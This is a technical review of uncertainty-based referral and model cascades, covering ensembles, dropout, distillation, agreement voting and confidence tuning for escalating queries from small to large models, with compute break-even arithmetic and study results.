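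In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) tested an ensemble that averaged the outputs of two compact networks of different designs. They compared it with the better of the two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. The average error rate among kept cases fell from 0.45% to 0.22%, and it fell in all five parts of the data. Calibration worsened, with the ECE rising from 0.025 to 0.034, and the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells where the single network missed 10. The ensemble could keep 73% of the images before making its first mistake, against 18% for the single network, though one confident mistake is enough to determine each figure.

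A single training run can also yield several predictions without dropout. In the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) combines the predictions of copies of the network saved during training and reports state-of-the-art results for deciding when to abstain. Rabanser also warns that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A referral system therefore needs checks on both the cases it refers and those it keeps.

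RETINA, its 2019 forerunner, and the thyroid and Pap smear studies did not test a distilled student. The nearest evidence is the 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues on tumor images, in which a credal student did slightly better than its ensemble. No published test seems to compare dropout, an ensemble and a student distilled from that ensemble on a clinical task at fixed referral rates.

The earlier results on photographs suggest that a student would come close to its ensemble on familiar scans, where the ensemble's advantage in ranking mistakes is small. On scans like the Indian ones, copying the ensemble would not be enough, because the RETINA ensemble left about a quarter of its mistakes unreferred even at a referral rate of 70%. A perfect student would leave the same mistakes unreferred.

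## Escalating from a small model to a large one

Escalation to a larger model resembles referral to a doctor, except that the second reader is another network. It makes mistakes of its own, and each call to it takes a known amount of computation. Engineers call a system that tries its models in order of size a cascade. With two models, a cascade handles each query in four steps:

1. The small model answers and produces an uncertainty score.
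2. The router compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the system returns the small model's answer.
4. Otherwise the system runs the large model from the beginning and returns its answer instead.

The small model therefore runs on every query, including those passed to the large one. A router that chooses a model from the question alone avoids this, but it can't use the small model's answer.

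Engineers usually set the threshold on labeled examples. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses 500 per task and puts the threshold near the 95th percentile of the scores of good answers, so about 5% of good answers escalate needlessly. This choice alone doesn't guarantee that the small model will keep a bad answer on at most 5% of queries, although the paper presents it as doing so. If bad answers had the same scores as good ones, 95% of them would stay with the small model. When measured, the small model kept a bad answer on 4.2% of queries, with a confidence interval of 2.5% to 6.6%. That rate applies only while new queries resemble the 500 examples.

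### Errors and useful escalations

An escalation score can be designed to predict either small-model error, where the small model's answer is wrong, or useful escalation, where the small model's answer is wrong and the large model's is right. Uncertainty predicts small-model error better than useful escalation, because both models tend to fail on the hardest queries.

| Query | Small model | Large model | Small-model error | Useful escalation |
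|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | right | right | no | no |
| Medium | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| Hard | wrong | wrong | yes | no |

The small model is usually most uncertain about the hard queries, so ranking queries by uncertainty puts the hard ones at the top, and the large model can't help with those.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured both targets at Cisco. They gave 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K to two Gemma-3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They scored each problem by the semantic entropy of ten answers from the small model. Their accuracy figures imply the following split.

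| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The large model could correct only about a third of the small model's errors. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but its AUROC for detecting when escalation would be useful was only 0.734.

Even a perfect detector of the small model's errors would have done no better at predicting useful escalations. It would rank every useful escalation above the 37.2% of problems that the small model got right, but it could not separate them from the 42.8% that both models got wrong. Its AUROC would be (37.2 + 42.8/2)/80, or 0.73. Two further runs by Pishehvar and colleagues gave 0.648 and 0.682. Semantic entropy was thus at most modestly useful for separating the errors that the large model could correct from those that it couldn't.

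### Estimating whether the large model will succeed

Escalating a query raises the expected number of right answers by the large model's chance of being right minus the small model's. Suppose the large model's chance is 0.35 and the small model's is 0.30 on one query, and they are 0.95 and 0.60 on another. A router that uses only the small model's confidence would escalate the first query before the second, although escalating the second would raise the expected number of right answers seven times as much.

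*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best rule for escalating from a small model to a large one depends on the confidence of both. In many ordinary classification tasks, the small model's confidence alone works nearly as well. Using it alone can work poorly when the large model is good at only some queries, when the labels are noisy, or when new data differ from the training data.

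Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, estimate the large model's confidence without running it. A language model with 86 million parameters predicts from the question how reliable the large model's answer would be. A small classifier combines this prediction with probabilities from the small model's internal layers to predict whether escalating would be useful. Its training labels come from running both models once on a set of training questions.

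Tests of the router used five sets of multiple-choice questions and LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The baseline was a cascade that used the small model's highest probability to decide which 20% or 40% of questions to escalate. The new router reached the same accuracy with 5.8% to 42.5% less total computation. The largest saving was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but a version without the prediction about the large model did slightly better there. The prediction helped on three of the five sets, and the rest of the improvement came from better assessment of the small model.

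### When a cascade saves computation

Let one pass through the small model be the unit of cost, and let a call to the large model cost $\gamma$ units. A router that needs $k$ passes per query and escalates a share $r$ of queries costs $k + r\gamma$ on average. Sending everything to the large model costs $\gamma$. The cascade is cheaper if

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

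The table gives the smallest cost ratio $\gamma$ at which a cascade breaks even.

| Source of the score | Passes $k$ | 10% escalated | 30% escalated | 50% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distilled student | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Five-member ensemble | 5 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Ten dropout passes | 10 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 20.0 |

If the large model uses 12 times as much computation as the small one and each cascade escalates 30% of inputs, the student's cascade would use 38% of the computation needed to run the large model on every input. The ensemble's would use 72%, and the dropout network's 113%.

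The formula assumes that every small-model pass takes the same compute, that training takes none and that no separate router runs. Real designs can use more or less compute than the formula gives. If dropout is confined to the last layer, for example, all the passes together take little more compute than one full pass. An ensemble and its student both require several training runs, so they save compute overall only after many queries.

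A five-member ensemble uses four more passes per query than a student, so by the same arithmetic it has to lower the escalation rate by $4/\gamma$ to offset the extra compute. That is 33 percentage points if the large model uses 12 times as much compute as the small one, and 4 points if it uses 100 times as much. Ten dropout passes would have to lower the rate by 75 or 9 points, respectively. An ensemble may well need fewer escalations than its student to reach the same accuracy, but a reduction of 33 points is implausible.

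The Cisco experiment shows how much the number of passes matters. It used ten sampled answers rather than ten dropout masks, but both require the same compute. Assuming compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the cascade used 16.7 units per query at an escalation rate of 56%, where accuracy was highest, compared with 12 units for always calling the large model.

Pishehvar and colleagues then repeated the test with fewer samples. With five, the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.865, as good as with ten, but with three it fell to 0.791. With five samples and a score that also used token probabilities, the cascade escalated 40% of problems and cost 9.8 units. It was more accurate than the large model alone (50.8% against 48.4%), partly because it did not escalate some problems that only the small model got right.

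A single pass doesn't guarantee a saving either. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of eight uncertainty scores in which small language models matched large ones on the 20% of queries where the small models were most confident. A cascade that uses the small model's answers only for those queries escalates the other 80%, which raises the break-even ratio to 5 for one pass, 25 for five passes and 50 for ten.

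### Agreement between different small models

A cascade can use several existing models, without anyone having to train an ensemble or any other component. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) put a group of small models at the first level and let them vote. If the share of votes for the most popular answer exceeds a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise the query moves to the next level. They set the threshold using a few held-out examples.

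Voting treats some cases differently from mutual information. In the four-member table, every member is close to undecided on input C, so mutual information is almost zero. But the vote is tied, so under voting the query sensibly escalates.

Kolawole and colleagues estimate the time or computation that a group of $k$ small models needs by multiplying the figure for one model by $k^{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is 0 if the models run one after another and 1 if they run fully in parallel. With $\rho = 1$, the estimate for the group is the same as for one model, which is right for waiting time but not for total computation. Their main plots count arithmetic operations but still set $\rho$ to 1, so they overstate the savings in computation.

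Using agreement to decide when to escalate is easier to justify when the large model costs much more than the small ones. In September 2024, the three small language models in the test cost $0.58 per million tokens together, while the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, cost $5.00. Running all three adds about 12% to the price of the large model, so a cascade with only these two levels would save money if it escalated fewer than 88% of queries. The full system, which also had a middle level, had an average price 2 to 25 times lower than that of earlier language-model cascades.

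Voting doesn't work for free text. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) measure how similar each answer is to the others. The system picks the answer with the highest average similarity and escalates if that similarity is low. The table compares such cascades with Llama 3.1 70B, the model they escalate to, and with the best cascade based on token probabilities. Both kinds of cascade had 40% of the large model's computation.

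| Task | Measure | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text (SQuAD) | accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| News summaries | overlap with reference | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English | translation quality | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia without a source text | accuracy | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Part of the advantage on the first three tasks comes from choosing the best of three answers rather than from a better escalation score. On trivia, agreement did worse than token probabilities. The groups mixed models from different families, such as Qwen, Llama and FLAN-T5. Disagreement between such different models can reveal errors that models with the same architecture and training data would share, so these results don't carry over to an ordinary deep ensemble or to a student distilled from one.

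Disagreement isn't always the better signal, even when several models are available. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested cheap models that return a verdict and a probability instead of text. The models had to find five kinds of error in 9,852 samples. One method took a majority vote of three models, and another asked the third model only when the first two disagreed. A confidence cascade let the most accurate model decide and handed off only the cases where it was least confident.

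The confidence cascade was more accurate than either alternative on all five kinds of error. On three of them, it matched or beat GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, at 1% to 3% of the cost. On contradictions and violated instructions, it brought little or no gain because the models made many of the same mistakes. This cascade passed cases to weaker models, so it compares confidence with disagreement but doesn't test escalation to a larger model.

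### Running further members only near the threshold

An ensemble can run only some of its members on a given query. In an ordinary early-exit cascade of ensemble members, the second member runs whenever the first is uncertain. This improves accuracy, but for routing it wastes passes on the most uncertain cases, which would escalate to the large model regardless of the second member's prediction. That prediction is likely to change the routing decision only for cases near the threshold.

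Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, run the second ensemble member only on cases whose uncertainty falls within a window around the threshold. The window covers 10% of cases on either side, so 20% of cases need two passes and the rest need one. They tested this on ImageNet with two ResNet-50 networks and measured the share of images that each system could keep at an error rate of 5%.

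| System | Images kept | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 4.09 |
| Full ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.18 |
| Ensemble with window | 57.0% | 4.91 |

The window preserved 85% of the ensemble's gain with only 20% more computation than a single network. In the break-even formula, an ensemble of $M$ members with a window that covers a share $w$ of cases needs

$$k = 1 + w(M-1)$$

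passes on average, or 1.2 here. Five members with the same window would need 1.8, which lowers the break-even ratio at 30% escalation from 7.1 to 2.6. Xia and Bouganis tested ensembles of two in the main experiments, so the figure for five shows only the cost, not how well such a system would rank cases.

The first member's output alone determines which cases get a second pass. On input B, where confident members contradict each other, the system would stop after the first member and would not detect the disagreement. A window therefore works better with a score based on the confidence of the average prediction, which Xia and Bouganis used to detect errors, than with mutual information.

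Unfamiliar inputs can also slow the system down, because more of them may fall inside the window. Xia and Bouganis recommend recalculating the window from the scores of recent inputs, which requires no labels. The method still requires training every ensemble member, so it replaces distillation only where computation per query is the main constraint.

### Controls for difficulty and headroom

An uncertainty score may do well simply because it tracks how hard a question looks. Pishehvar and colleagues found this in their early results on chains of additions and other arithmetic operations. Semantic entropy detected small-model error with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs on the same 96 problems. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which can be done before running a model, reached 0.839 and 0.830.

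On GSM8K, the difficulty baseline was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. A router would not have this information, but even with it the baseline's AUROC was only 0.649, compared with 0.871 for semantic entropy. A second sample of 150 problems gave almost the same result, 0.621 for difficulty and 0.863 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy therefore contained information about individual problems beyond their number of steps.

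Headroom is the most that a perfect router could improve accuracy over using the large model alone. It equals the share of queries that only the small model gets right, since the large model already does as well as the pair can on the others. Headroom was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the arithmetic problems, where even a perfect router could hardly have improved accuracy, though it could still have saved computation. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models were wrong on 72% of questions in a preliminary test. Looking up the facts would help more there than using a larger model.

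Pishehvar and colleagues also compared the router with random escalation at the same rate. On GSM8K, the largest difference was at an escalation rate of 56%, where accuracy was 52.8% with the router and 43.5% with random escalation. Of the problems the router escalated, the small model had already answered 13.5% correctly, and the large model replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 4.3%.

These results come from one pair of models, and the larger one solved fewer than half of the problems. The 256-token limit on answers may have cut off some long solutions from both models. If so, the limit raised the share of problems on which both failed, and the gap between the two targets may be smaller in other systems.

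### Tuning one model's confidence

Instead of approximating an ensemble, an engineer can train the small model to be less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a loss called Gatekeeper, applied after ordinary training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} -\log p_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\text{KL}\bigl(p_i\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\bigr)$$

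Here $p_i$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, $y_i$ is the true class, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. The first sum raises the model's confidence in correct predictions, and the second moves incorrect predictions towards $\mathcal{U}$. For example, if a ten-class model is wrong with a confidence of 0.9, the second sum moves its prediction towards 0.1 for every class. The tuned model needs only one pass per query.

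With a low weight $\alpha$, the small model separates right answers from wrong ones better but is less accurate, because training does less to correct its errors on hard examples. Rabanser and colleagues measured what share of the possible improvement over random escalation a score achieves. On two sets of science questions, with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, tuning raised this share by factors of 7 and 10. Since the share can't exceed 1, a tenfold rise means that the untuned model had achieved at most a tenth of the possible improvement. The comparison covered untuned models and models prompted to express doubt, but no dropout networks or ensembles.

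Gatekeeper learns from the small model's mistakes on its training data. A small model that fits that data almost perfectly makes few mistakes on it, so Gatekeeper may need new labeled examples. Distillation has a similar problem when the ensemble's members agree on nearly all of the transfer data.

Language models can also learn to answer "I don't know." *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers and arranged them from most to least cautious. When one model answered "I don't know," the question went to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 answers. The models differed in their training penalties, so the result provides little evidence about escalating from a small model to a large one.

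Recalibrating the score after training is simpler still. *UCCI* (2026) fits an increasing curve that converts the margin between token probabilities into a probability of error. This lowered the expected calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. At the same accuracy, the resulting cascade cost less than three others, including one with a threshold on entropy.

*UCCI* attributes most of the value to converting the score into a probability. But an increasing curve leaves the queries in the same order, so the conversion only helps in choosing the threshold. Any improvement in how queries are ranked for escalation has to come from the margin itself.

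### Testing dropout and distillation directly

Gatekeeper's image experiments come close to testing a student distilled from an ensemble. On two datasets, the small network was distilled from the large network to which it escalated, and the untuned version used its own confidence to decide when to escalate. On TinyImageNet, Gatekeeper achieved roughly twice as much of the possible improvement as the untuned version, so the student's original confidence score could be improved considerably. However, the student learned from a single large network and not from the disagreement of an ensemble.

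A stronger model can also judge the comparisons on which a reward model is uncertain. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Their uncertainty score takes one forward pass and is higher for pairs of answers that are farther from the training data in the network's internal features. They chose a score that measures only epistemic uncertainty because a stronger judge can't settle a comparison on which people have different preferences.

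The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer regardless of style.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The most uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. When 44.1% of pairs were escalated, the run took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 seconds with random ones. Escalated queries can therefore take longer than the average call to the large model, which raises the break-even ratio. Using the uncertainty score was still worthwhile despite the extra time. On RewardBench, another test of reward models, escalating uncertain pairs reached 90.6% and escalating random pairs reached 89.1%, each in about 540 seconds.

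Xu and colleagues mention dropout and ensembles as alternatives that need several passes, but do not test them. No published experiment seems to have used disagreement from Monte Carlo dropout, or from a student distilled from an ensemble, to decide when to escalate from a small model to a large one, and compared the results with those from the ensemble itself.

Such an experiment would need one task, one large model and small networks of a single architecture. It would compare a plain network's confidence, the same network's confidence after Gatekeeper, ten dropout passes, a five-member ensemble with and without a window, and two students of that ensemble, one trained on its average and one on its spread. The large model would answer every test query once, and its stored answers would be reused for all the candidates. Those answers could be used to score both small-model error and useful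 escalation, and to check the headroom before training anything else.

A comparison of escalation methods should mainly report accuracy at equal total computation, counting the extra passes, with thresholds chosen on separate data. Comparing at equal escalation rates would favor the methods that use the most passes. An ensemble also gives better answers than one network, so a second analysis should pair each method's uncertainty score with the same small-model answers to isolate how well the score ranks inputs. The test should include a difficulty baseline and a set of unfamiliar inputs, where distilled students have lost the most relative to ensembles.

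A comparison of the student and the ensemble as routers would also need more than the 250 problems in the Cisco study. If the two routers led to different results on 5% of queries, detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy would take about 2,000 queries. The choice between them would depend on how much larger a share of queries the student has to escalate to match the ensemble's accuracy. If the large model costs 100 times as much to run as the small one, the ensemble is worth its extra passes only when that difference exceeds four percentage points.
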